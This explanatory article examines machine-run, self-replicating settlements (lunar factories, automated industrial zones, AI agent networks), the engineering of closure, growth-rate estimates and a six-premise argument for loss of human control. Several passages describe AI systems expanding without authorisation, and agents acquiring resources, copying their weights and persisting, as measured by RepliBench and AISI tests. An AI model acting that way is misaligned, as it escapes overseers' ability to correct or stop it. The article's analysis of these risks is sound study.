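# Machine-run settlements that grow without permission: loss of human control and the gradual concentration of power

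## What a machine-run settlement is, and the argument for concern

A machine-run settlement is a site or network that machines operate, repair and expand, while people at most supervise. It could stand on the Moon or in an industrial district on Earth, or it could consist of programs running on rented computers. Nobody has yet reported one that sustains itself. People who study the risks of AI are interested in the idea for two reasons. A settlement that no longer depends on people might outgrow the limits they set and become impossible to stop. One that still obeys its owners might give them more power than anyone else could take back.

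In a thought experiment called Project Moonbeam, an engineer must judge whether it is feasible and safe to seed the Moon with self-replicating robots that would build a vast array of solar panels and beam the energy to Earth. The engineer may send as much equipment as the job takes at the start, but nothing afterward. The colony must then produce all its own materials, energy and software, because a later government may not keep up the deliveries that an earlier one promised. The only remaining link with Earth is a channel through which people state how much energy they want and where the beam should point.

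The colony may spread to nearby asteroids for material it needs, but only after asking over that channel and receiving explicit permission. It needs the same permission for anything else it does beyond the Moon. Earth is permanently off limits. If a request for energy has high enough priority, the colony must meet it even if it has to sacrifice its own long-term growth or survival. The engineer is responsible for any persistent withholding of energy, any use of the beam as a weapon or other hostile act, any expansion without permission, and any other sign that the colony's aims have strayed far enough to call for outside intervention. Medicine has extended the engineer's life indefinitely, so the engineer would still be held responsible if the design worked for fifty years and then failed.

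Self-sufficiency protects the colony from a change of government on Earth because it removes the ordinary way a government stops a project, which is to cut off its supplies. People can then influence the colony only through the communication channel, which is useful only while the colony acts on the messages it receives.

### Terms

Moonbeam illustrates most of the terms used in this subject. The seed is the equipment that people deliver at the start and from which the settlement grows. Closure is the share of what a settlement needs for its upkeep and growth that it can make itself. Moonbeam requires 100 per cent closure, whereas an ordinary factory has very little because it buys its machines, power and spare parts. Doubling time is the time a settlement takes to double in size, whether measured in tonnes of machinery, watts or running programs.

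Authorisation means permission for a given expansion from someone entitled to give it. Oversight is people's ability to see what the settlement does and judge it, and control is their ability to change or stop what it does without losses they couldn't bear. People can have oversight without control. For example, the engineer might watch through a telescope as robots left for an asteroid without permission, and be unable to do anything about it. Loss of control is the state in which people no longer have control, and the point of no return is the size or date after which a human response would come too late. The definition of control includes bearable losses because people willing to lose enough can destroy almost any machine. If a country could shut a settlement down only by blacking out its own cities for years, it would have lost control of the settlement by this definition.

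Influence is the ability to affect what others decide, whether or not anyone intends it. Power concentration occurs when a few people or machines gain decisive influence.

### Three forms

An off-world base like Moonbeam's has the clearest boundary of any machine-run settlement, because it is physically separate from Earth. The distance gives people on Earth some protection, but it also makes inspection slow and expensive.

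An automated industrial zone on Earth would join mines, power stations, factories and repair shops, with robots in place of a workforce. Car manufacturing gives some measure of how close present plants come to this. Tesla's production line for the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, is about 78 per cent automated, according to Teslarati's *Tesla has a Cybercab problem nobody saw coming* (2026), and the company's stated goal is 100 per cent. Automation does not amount to closure, because the line makes cars rather than more production lines, and people decide whether Tesla builds another. In October 2026 Tesla did not run the line every day, because it made cars faster than the company could put them into service. A zone that expanded by itself would do so among neighbours, suppliers and customers, on the territory that Moonbeam puts out of bounds.

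A network of software agents has no physical site. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Agents that earned money online could pay for the computers they ran on, restore copies that failed and rent more machines for more copies. Such a network makes neither chips nor electricity, so it has almost no closure in the strict sense. It would have to buy what it needed, and could keep going only as long as someone would sell to it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI firm xAI in February 2026, is developing a platform that could lead towards such a network. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, lists the platform as Macrohard, meant among other things to "create a fully AI-operated software company". This is a stated aim, and a company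 without human staff could still have human owners who direct it.

### SpaceX's plan for the Moon

SpaceX also has the real plan closest to Moonbeam. A NASA study group designed a self-growing lunar factory on paper in 1980, but SpaceX has rockets and raised $86 billion when it went public in June 2026. On 8 February 2026, Musk posted that the company had shifted focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought possible in less than ten years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026). Three days later he told xAI's staff that lunar factories would build satellites carrying AI computers, and that a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that needs no rocket, would send them into deep space.

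In a memo that month, quoted in The Space Review article *Musk's Moon mania*, Musk wrote of launching 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year. The same article cites an estimate that AI data centres in the United States used about four gigawatts in 2024. Even Musk's lower figure would add about 125,000 times that amount each year.

Musk returned to the plan on 4 August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company. Under the plan, as Wall (2026) reported in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, robots would scale up manufacturing on the Moon, making it possible to build the mass driver, while other lunar plants would produce solar panels and radiators for the satellites. Musk gave no details of the robot workforce. SpaceX's prospectus is more sober in tone but describes similar aims. In it, the company says it intends to build the mass driver, names a lunar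 presence as a goal, and looks forward to a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization".

Much would still come from Earth. Gerut (2026) reports in *‘Pure insanity’* that, according to the filings, SpaceX would mine the Moon's soil for aluminium, titanium and silicon and make most of each satellite from them, but would ship in chips and other materials. The factories would also come from Earth, in pieces. Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, told Gerut that nobody planning industry on the Moon imagines a human workforce there, because it would be too expensive and too dangerous.

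This kind of closure might be high by weight, but it would still fall short of Moonbeam's in the way that matters, because whoever could cut off the chips could stop the satellites. SpaceX itself would largely hold that power, since it owns the rockets and lists Terafab, a chip-making initiative, among its projects.

None of this exists on the Moon yet. Starship, the rocket that is to carry the equipment, was still making test flights in November 2026, and it must refuel in Earth orbit before it can go further. In a commentary of 3 December, *The U.S.-China Race Back to the Moon Enters a Critical Phase* (2026), PJ Media wrote that no one had attempted this refuelling and that a demonstration was due in early 2027, with an uncrewed Moon landing to follow. NASA (2026) plans to test Starship with a crew capsule in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, using a lander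 from either SpaceX or Blue Origin.

NASA's safety advisers estimate that a lunar trip needs 22 refuelling flights, while Musk estimates six to eight, as Cuthbertson reported in *Starship launch today is ‘profound’ test for Nasa’s Moon mission*. If cargo trips need as much fuel as crewed ones, a seed that took a hundred landings would need between 600 and 2,200 refuelling flights.

The robots likely to do the work are no further along. Wall presumes that Musk is counting on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Clubic's *Et maintenant, SpaceX veut construire des usines sur la Lune* reports that at the start of 2026 no Optimus was doing productive work, even in Tesla's own factories. The first satellites are to be built in a Texas factory and deployed as early as late 2027, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk calls Earth’s data centers “peanuts”*.

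Opinions vary widely on whether the lunar part will happen. SpaceX warned investors that its lunar plans rely on unproven technologies and may never become commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosing them also shields companies from liability, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail. Robert Zubrin, the best-known advocate of settling Mars, objects that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city. The Space Review noted in February that Musk had given no schedule beyond the remark about ten years, and said lunar satellite factories might be decades away. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, told Gerut that the plan was "pure insanity" but that lunar factories were "very feasible".

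### The argument in six premises

The case for concern can be set out as six premises about any machine-run settlement, so it does not depend on SpaceX or the Moon.

1. The settlement can sustain itself, so that people cannot stop it by withholding supplies.
2. It grows fast compared with the time people take to respond.
3. It goes beyond what anyone entitled to do so has authorised.
4. The pressure to expand persists, so that correcting one overstep does not prevent the next.
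5. Size becomes influence over what people and institutions decide.
6. People cannot reverse the expansion at a cost they can bear, or they could and will not.

If all six hold of the same settlement, the result is a lasting loss of control.

How fast the settlement grows matters only relative to how quickly people can respond. Suppose people need a time R to notice a problem, agree on what to do and do it, and the settlement doubles in size every T. By the time they have acted, it has grown by a factor of 2^(R/T). If the response takes two years and the settlement doubles every six months, it will be 16 times as large. If it doubles every ten years, it will be about 15 per cent larger, and the plan they drew up at the start will probably still work.

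A single unauthorised expansion that people notice and undo is an accident, like those in every industry. The argument therefore needs a persistent cause that keeps pushing the settlement to expand. Moonbeam offers one possible cause, the drift of a self-copying system towards growth for its own sake. A more ordinary cause might also be enough, such as customers on Earth asking for more energy every year from a colony built to meet their requests. The argument does not require the machines to be conscious or hostile.

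Growth by itself harms nobody. A million robots in an empty crater could have no effect on any decision on Earth. A settlement gains influence when people come to depend on what it supplies. This can happen through many small steps, without a takeover at any point, a process that some writers call gradual disempowerment. Dependence also makes the process harder to reverse. If Earth had other sources of electricity, it might be able to bomb a rogue lunar colony and suffer little for it. Destroying the machinery that runs a country's own electricity supply would do that country much more harm, so its government might leave the machinery alone even if it could still shut it down.

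An objector needs to refute only one premise to defeat the argument. SpaceX's current plan would not satisfy the first premise, because a lunar factory that depends on chips from Earth is not self-sustaining in the sense required. But the premises are not independent. If a settlement needs no supplies and doubles quickly, there is less time to catch an overstep, and the overstep is harder to undo.

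### How power could pass to a few people

Most people could also lose their say in a way that requires fewer assumptions. A settlement could follow its orders and still keep growing because its owners are ambitious. They would authorise each expansion, so there would be no overstep to detect. The settlement would not need to be fully self-sufficient if its owners controlled whatever it could not make. The argument requires only that the settlement becomes large, that its size gives its owners influence over everyone else, and that nobody outside the group can reverse the arrangement.

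SpaceX's share structure shows how few people might hold the right to authorise a settlement's growth. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, against one for the shares on sale to the public, and the company told investors that Musk would control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval. Futurum Group, in *SpaceX S-1*, put his share of the votes at 85 per cent. Controlling a company is very different from controlling a country, and SpaceX still answers to regulators. It applied to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellite communications in the US, before launching its planned million data-centre satellites. Cantrell told Gerut that Musk is building "a nation state", with no actual state competing against him.

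Moonbeam's rules leave the same question open. They specify what the colony must do with a request for energy but not who may send one. If the colony came to supply all of Earth's energy, as its sponsors hope, a small group that controlled the channel for these requests could decide which countries received energy, while the colony kept to its mission.

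## When a settlement can keep going without people

To sustain itself without people, a machine-run settlement would have to repair its machines and replace the ones that wear out. To grow, it would also have to build more of them. This raises the question of whether a machine can build another as complex as itself.

### Von Neumann's machine

Many people have thought that machines could not copy themselves. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) reviewed the usual objections in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, an assembly line makes cars, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself, and since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and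 so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this regress. He imagined a machine with an arm, moving among spare parts and following instructions on a tape. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it is not. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second body like its own. The new machine can't do anything with a blank tape, so the first machine copies its own tape onto it and switches the new machine on.

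The machine follows the tape as instructions while it builds, then copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore needs to describe only the machine's body, not the tape itself, which ends the regress. Living things seem to reproduce by much the same logic.

Von Neumann described this machine only informally. His proof used a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states and changing according to the states of its neighbours. He showed that a pattern on such a grid could work as a general-purpose computer and construct other patterns, including a copy of itself.

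The proof answers the logical objection but leaves most of the engineering unsolved, because it assumes a sea of finished parts. How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on what its surroundings provide. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot to copy itself. A factory that starts from lunar soil has to do far more. The NASA team estimated that its instructions would take up to a trillion bits, about a hundred times their figure for the human genome.

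### Closure, self-sufficiency and autonomy

A settlement has materials closure if it can extract every substance it needs from its surroundings, and parts closure if it can make every component of its own machines. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct all this work without outside instructions. A settlement with all four has full closure, but it is not isolated, since it still takes in sunlight and soil.

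To keep going without people, a settlement must make every kind of part it needs at least as fast as those parts wear out. A factory that can make every type of bearing it uses will still run down if it makes only nine bearings for every ten that wear out.

Premise 1 holds only if a settlement is both autonomous and self-sufficient. An autonomous lunar plant might make every decision itself, from where to dig to which robot to mend, and still stop working when its last spare chip failed. People could shut it down by sending no more chips. A factory could also be self-sufficient without being autonomous. The NASA team pointed out that people on Earth could steer a lunar factory by remote control while it made all its own hardware. They could stop that factory by sending no more commands.

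A factory that cannot make ball bearings needs a machine that makes them, and that machine may have parts the factory cannot make either. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part to produce it. If the average is one half, the list of parts ends up twice as long as it began. If it is nine tenths, the list ends up ten times as long, and if it is one or more, the list never stops growing.

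### NASA's 100-ton seed

The 1980 study remains one of the most detailed attempts to design a factory that copies itself. The idea appealed to NASA because of a calculation made the year before, when a working group considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the group estimated that an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years and a self-copying one less than 20. The leaders of the 1980 summer study still planned to avoid the subject because they thought it was controversial, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted on it, and four participants formed a separate team.

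They worked out two designs. In one, a factory builds complete copies of itself, while in the other a single factory grows outward from a seed. The growing factory had eight subsystems, with these estimated masses.

| Subsystem | Task | Mass in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Helps robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
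| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and makes process chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts and machines parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, builds machines and repairs them | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Directs the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |

After landing, robots would put up a small solar array, level the site and start building the floor. After a year of unpacking, the seed would form a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc, bring it in for processing, and return the waste as landfill on which the factory could expand.

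The masses add up to between 63 and 146 tons, which is consistent with a 100-ton seed but hardly confirms the figure. The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon, and assumed that the seed could make its own weight in machinery each year. The low estimate includes 137 kilograms for fabrication, so it cannot cover the three tons of equipment for making electronics that the team listed separately. The team called the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

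To test materials closure, the team asked how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. For any element, this is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the machinery by weight, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent. Iron makes up about 13 per cent of the soil in the lunar plains. If machinery were half iron, the factory would need about four kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. Carbon makes up only about 0.01 per cent, so machinery containing just 1 per cent carbon would need about 100 kilograms. If the factory extracts all its elements from the same soil, the scarcest one, relative to need, sets the total.

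The team calculated how much soil was needed to make a kilogram of machinery from three different sets of elements. With the 84 elements that American industry used, the figure was 2,984 kilograms. A simpler list of 28 elements, based on average American consumption, reduced it to 1,631, and the factory's own design, with 18 elements, reduced it to 45. In every case the factory reached 90 per cent closure with no more than 14 kilograms of soil, so most of the soil was needed for the last 10 per cent.

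This test of chemistry shows that lunar soil contains the right elements in usable amounts, but not whether a factory could turn the silicon into a processor. To address that larger problem, the team drew up eleven questions, such as whether the system could assemble all its machines, make all their parts and repair all its subsystems. If any answer was no, the designers would add equipment and go through the questions again. The team thought this procedure was workable in theory but cumbersome.

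They concluded that full closure was achievable in principle, but that it might make more sense at first to import 5 to 10 per cent of the factory's mass. These imports, which engineers call "vitamin parts", are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies had estimated 90 to 96 per cent closure for lunar factories that made products but did not copy themselves. Those figures may be too high for a factory that copies itself, because it must also make its own machine tools and therefore needs more kinds of parts.

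The team also proposed a series of demonstrations. A robot would first build a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to build another to prove that it could do the same. Later robots would start from metal bars and sheets, and the last ones from raw soil. NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the plan, according to Freitas and Merkle.

### How imports limit growth

Even a small need for imports limits how fast a settlement can grow. At 96 per cent closure, every 100 tons of new machinery includes 4 tons of imports. If rockets can deliver no more than 100 tons a year, the settlement can add at most 100 / 0.04 = 2,500 tons of machinery a year, however large it becomes.

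The limit on imports would not at first slow a 100-ton seed that doubled every year. In its fifth year it would add 1,600 tons and import 64. In the sixth it would need 128 tons of imports to double again, but the rockets could bring only 100 tons a year. From then on it could add only 2,500 tons a year, so its growth would be linear instead of exponential.

Repairs limit growth further. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year and replacements need the same share of imports, a settlement stops growing at 25,000 tons because upkeep uses its entire delivery.

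Higher closure raises the limit that imports place on growth but doesn't remove it. With 100 tons of imports a year, a settlement could add 10,000 tons a year at 99 per cent closure and 100,000 tons at 99.9 per cent. High closure also makes stockpiling easier. A 1,000-ton settlement at 99.9 per cent closure that replaced a tenth of its machinery each year would need only 100 kilograms of imports annually. One ton of the right parts in storage would keep it running for ten years after the last delivery, so people who tried to stop it by withholding imports might have to wait that long.

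### Starting dependent and closing the gaps later

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed a way to reach full closure without landing a complete factory. They would start with equipment that cannot copy itself and improve it over six generations. The first landing, of 7.7 tons, would bring excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots.

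These machines would build a second generation out of poor alloys. It would be cruder than the first, weigh two and a half times as much, and use electronics from Earth. Later generations would add plastics, rubber and better metals. The third would make its own circuit boards and import the chips. Builders on the Moon would then use chips from Earth to build lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the fifth generation would make chips there. People on Earth would operate the robots remotely at first, despite a round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds, and hand over more of the work as the robots improved.

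In the team's spreadsheet model, landing 12 tons on the Moon over about 20 years is enough to build an industry of 156 tons with 60 robots. Landing 41 tons and manufacturing at full speed produces up to 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots. The model also shows that if the Moon never makes its own chips, the mass of imports grows exponentially along with the industry until it costs too much to launch.

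However, the model cannot show that the last gap would close, because the shares of electronics made on the Moon, which rise from 90 per cent in the third generation to 100 per cent in the sixth, are targets that the team fed into it. For the hardest step, the team relies on a prediction that after another couple of decades robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The main cases also assume that printers produce half a kilogram an hour. Commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15, and at that speed one generation could need ten years to make the next. If assembly took the robots three times as long, the landed mass would rise to about 83 tons. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators.

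### Doing without chips

A lunar factory might instead do without chips. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery argues that a chip foundry is "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system because it requires roughly 30 different physical and chemical processes. He therefore looks for simpler technology that a factory could make from lunar materials.

Iron would be the main material. The factory would make it by heating the lunar mineral ilmenite with hydrogen. This also produces water, which the factory can split into oxygen and reusable hydrogen. Nickel and cobalt are scarce on the Moon, but metal asteroids that struck it long ago may have left deposits. Carbon is scarce too, so Ellery limits plastic to uses such as insulating wires and chooses silicones, which need less carbon. Making silicones requires chlorine, which he would import from Earth as salt and recycle.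 He sees this dependence on Earth as an advantage because it would give people some control over the factory's growth.

Vacuum tubes, the glass valves used in early computers, would replace transistors. They are simple and can be durable. One in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. Ellery would use small circuits that imitate nerve cells instead of a general-purpose computer. His group put two of these artificial neurons on a small robot, which then steered around obstacles.

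The electric motor is the crucial component, because diggers, pumps, machine tools and printers all depend on it. RepRap, a 3D printer designed to copy itself, can print its own plastic parts but not its motors, metal rods or electronics. Ellery's group had not printed a working motor either. Their first design used wires that contract when heated, but friction between its printed plastic parts hampered it. A metal version turned only about once a second. A conventional motor worked much better, but they had printed only the steel layers of its core, and the struts joining those layers would let unwanted currents flow. They had not yet printed circuits. Ellery concludes that self-replicating machines are "within reach", which goes well beyond these results.

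By Ellery's own account, a factory without a chip foundry has to do without present-day computers and software. It could run simple controllers, but not the AI a settlement would need to handle problems its designers didn't foresee. A small settlement may therefore have to choose between importing chips for capable AI and making its own crude electronics. A settlement could avoid this choice if it grew large enough to support a chip industry, as Metzger and colleagues hope.

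Freitas and Gilbreath write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". Human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, but it uses a worldwide division of labour and millions of workers to do so. An automated industrial zone on Earth would have less reason to become self-sufficient, since it could buy chips like any other business. It would then depend on trade to survive, and its suppliers could refuse to sell to it.

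### Networks of software agents

Software can copy itself largely without having to manufacture anything. By 1980 programmers had written self-copying programs in many programming languages. A network of AI agents resembles von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts, with rented computers as the parts. But these parts are not free, so the network needs money, computing power and access to the accounts and services that provide them.

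A network of agents can support itself only if it earns at least as much as it costs to run. If each agent costs $1,000 a month and earns $1,100, it covers its own costs and a tenth of the cost of running another copy. If each earns only $900, the network shrinks unless someone subsidises it. More copies doing the same work may also drive down the price of that work, so a network could break even while small and lose money as it grew.

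An early report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studied the risks of AI, called the necessary abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues defined this as the ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. *RepliBench*, a later set of 86 tasks in 20 families, tests four parts of replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), copying the model onto other computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. The RepliBench researchers tested five leading models of the time and judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, but found that the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

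That judgement was about models that newer ones have since surpassed. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It cautioned that success in a controlled test does not show that a model could replicate under real conditions.

According to UK AISI, a model that cannot do all the RepliBench tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that passes every one might still fail to do the whole job. The researchers ran the tasks in sealed environments and, where possible, used simulated payment processors and cloud companies. Real companies could investigate a suspicious customer or close an account, and an agent would have to keep finding ways to pay and places to run for months.

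Even an agent that managed all this would depend on sellers. Premise 1 could still hold for it if there were many sellers and they could not tell the agent from an ordinary customer, because if one company refused, the agent could buy from another.

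## How fast a settlement could grow

Premise 2 holds if a settlement grows fast compared with the time people take to respond. If it doubles in size every T years, its size after t years is

size = seed × 2^(t/T).

A 100-ton seed that doubles every year will weigh 3,200 tons after five years, about 102,000 tons after ten and about 105 million tons after twenty. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. After twenty years, the same seed would weigh only about 102,000 tons if it doubled every two years, and 1,600 tons if it doubled every five. These figures assume a constant doubling time, so they stop applying once the settlement runs short of land, energy or imports.

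### Why early growth looks harmless

Suppose an automated sector produces 0.1 per cent of a country's output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. The ratio of the sector to the rest of the economy then rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94, each year. The sector takes about 3.5 years to reach 1 per cent of output and about 7 more to reach half.

Someone who watched only the country's total output would notice little at first, because the economy would grow by 3.1 per cent in the first year instead of 3. Once the sector reached 1 per cent of output, growth would be about 4 per cent a year, which could be mistaken for an ordinary good year. By the time the sector reached half of output, growth would be more than 50 per cent a year. A government that waited until the sector made up a tenth of output would have a little over three years before it made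 up half.

This arithmetic shows what yearly doubling would look like, but not whether it could happen. Nobody has built an industry that copies itself without workers, so researchers have used what factories and robots cost and produce today to try to estimate how fast one could grow.

### Estimates from factories and wages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two such estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They assume today's machinery and cheap, plentiful AI that controls robots as skillfully as people control their own bodies.

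One estimate compares the value of a factory's buildings and equipment with the value it adds in a year. A $1 billion factory that adds $0.5 billion a year takes two years to produce its own value. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to American manufacturing, which they say added $2.6 billion in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital.

Those figures must be in trillions. According to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official data, hotels and other accommodation alone held $579 billion of fixed assets in 2022, and all private fixed assets came to $66.4 trillion. Manufacturing's $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 8 per cent of that total. The error in units affects both figures equally, so the answer is still 5.4 / 2.6, or about two years. Davidson and Hadshar also print the ratio upside down in their summary table, but they use it correctly in the calculation.

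They then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour costs, which they put at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the labour costs, and better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They therefore estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

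The estimate treats a dollar of any manufactured product as a dollar of new factory. But much of American manufacturing output is goods like food and medicine, which can't be used to build factories. The estimate also ignores wear. On the other hand, the two-year figure assumes that no new equipment starts work until the factory has produced its own value. If every new machine started work as soon as it was made, the doubling time would be about 17 months.

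The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work day and night and be twice as productive as the average person. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

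That price assumes that the robot's maker can use an existing factory. Accountants might spread that factory's cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, their makers would have to build a new set of factories each year, and the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. To double the number in five months, they would have to build those factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it on the assumption that AI removes the cost of human mental work from robot making, which again gives about a year or less.

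They rightly give this estimate less weight than the one based on factories, because a robot that earns its price by stacking shelves has not built another robot. Its owner can buy another only if a factory has spare capacity, and robots would earn less as they became common. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar calculation, with a doubling time in months, but it applies only if factory construction does not limit growth.

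Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time "on the order of a year" in the main text, but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix. They report that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. But each of those industries was a small part of a much larger economy that supplied its materials and workers, so their growth is weak evidence about an industry that has to supply itself.

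Forethought also expects growth to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper. It estimates that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the number of robots at first doubled once a year, and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on, so the total time would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. Physical growth cannot be unlimited, so this pattern must eventually break down. Forethought uses animals with brains as a guide to the fastest possible speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

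### Binder's calculation for a whole economy

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

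Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. For example, suppose an economy makes only one product, and making a dollar's worth each year uses up 50 cents' worth of materials, wears out 10 cents' worth of machinery and requires 60 cents' worth of machinery in place. That leaves 40 cents for new machinery, which is two-thirds of the value of the existing machinery. If the economy reinvests all of this continuously, it grows at a rate of 0.67 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.67 years, or just over one year.

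An economy with hundreds of industries must also produce steel, cranes and motors in the right proportions. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If it reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. He attributes today's slow growth to the shortage of workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and there is little point in building many more factories without workers to staff them.

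Binder's more technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, covers 398 sectors and shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| Robots and computers replace workers; plants run as much as they do now | 1.2 |
| Plants run at emergency rates | 0.9 |
| Emergency rates, with construction delays and costlier mining | 1.2 |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumers | 2.2 |

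These figures assume a $30,000 robot body that does the work of about four people by running almost all the time. Binder writes in his article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in his technical results, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to just over two when both costs are ten times higher and plants run as they do now.

The doubling time could also fall. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder considers how producers might adapt to cheap robot labour without inventing anything. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. His central estimate is then four to eight months, though he is unsure how far several of these changes could go.

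All these speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow nearly that fast immediately. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift to that mix while keeping consumption at or above its present level. He measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, because everything needs energy and its supply is slow to expand. With half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of six months, utility output takes 4.3 years to double, then another 2.3 to double again. With 30 per cent reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

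This slow start could give people several years to respond, but it could also mislead them. If they expected the next doubling to take as long as the first, they would have only about half the time they planned for.

### What could slow growth down

Binder's method gives the fastest growth an economy could sustain under his assumptions, not a forecast. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is.

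The most important assumption is that AI can do all the cognitive work. In August 2026 Binder judged that AI systems were not close to this, and wrote that he had failed to automate his own job. He argues that once AI can do every remote job, it will also be able to operate robots, because remote work already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. He considers the machinery less of an obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and AI-controlled robots can already fold laundry.

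*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the idea that AI capable of remote work would soon be able to do physical work with robots. Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving and handling things is often harder for machines than reasoning. In a numerical example in the paper, AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years but physical work only after about 92.

This gap follows from the numbers chosen for the example, in which an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and available computing grows at a rate of 0.2 a year. If computing grew twice as fast, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to 40. The paper's figure for physical work is also about 280 times the computing that Binder assumes is enough to match a whole human brain. The example shows that robots could lag far behind thinking machines, but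 it gives little reason to expect a gap of 80 years.

#### Tasks that machines cannot do

Even very good AI might leave a few tasks to people. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model, more of one task cannot easily make up for less of another, so the tasks people still do hold back output even after machines have taken over most of the others. As a result, automation raises the growth rate only very slowly.

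Binder replies that people could move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. His reply works best if the remaining tasks are easy to learn. Former drivers, for example, could not quickly replace the specialists who keep chip plants running.

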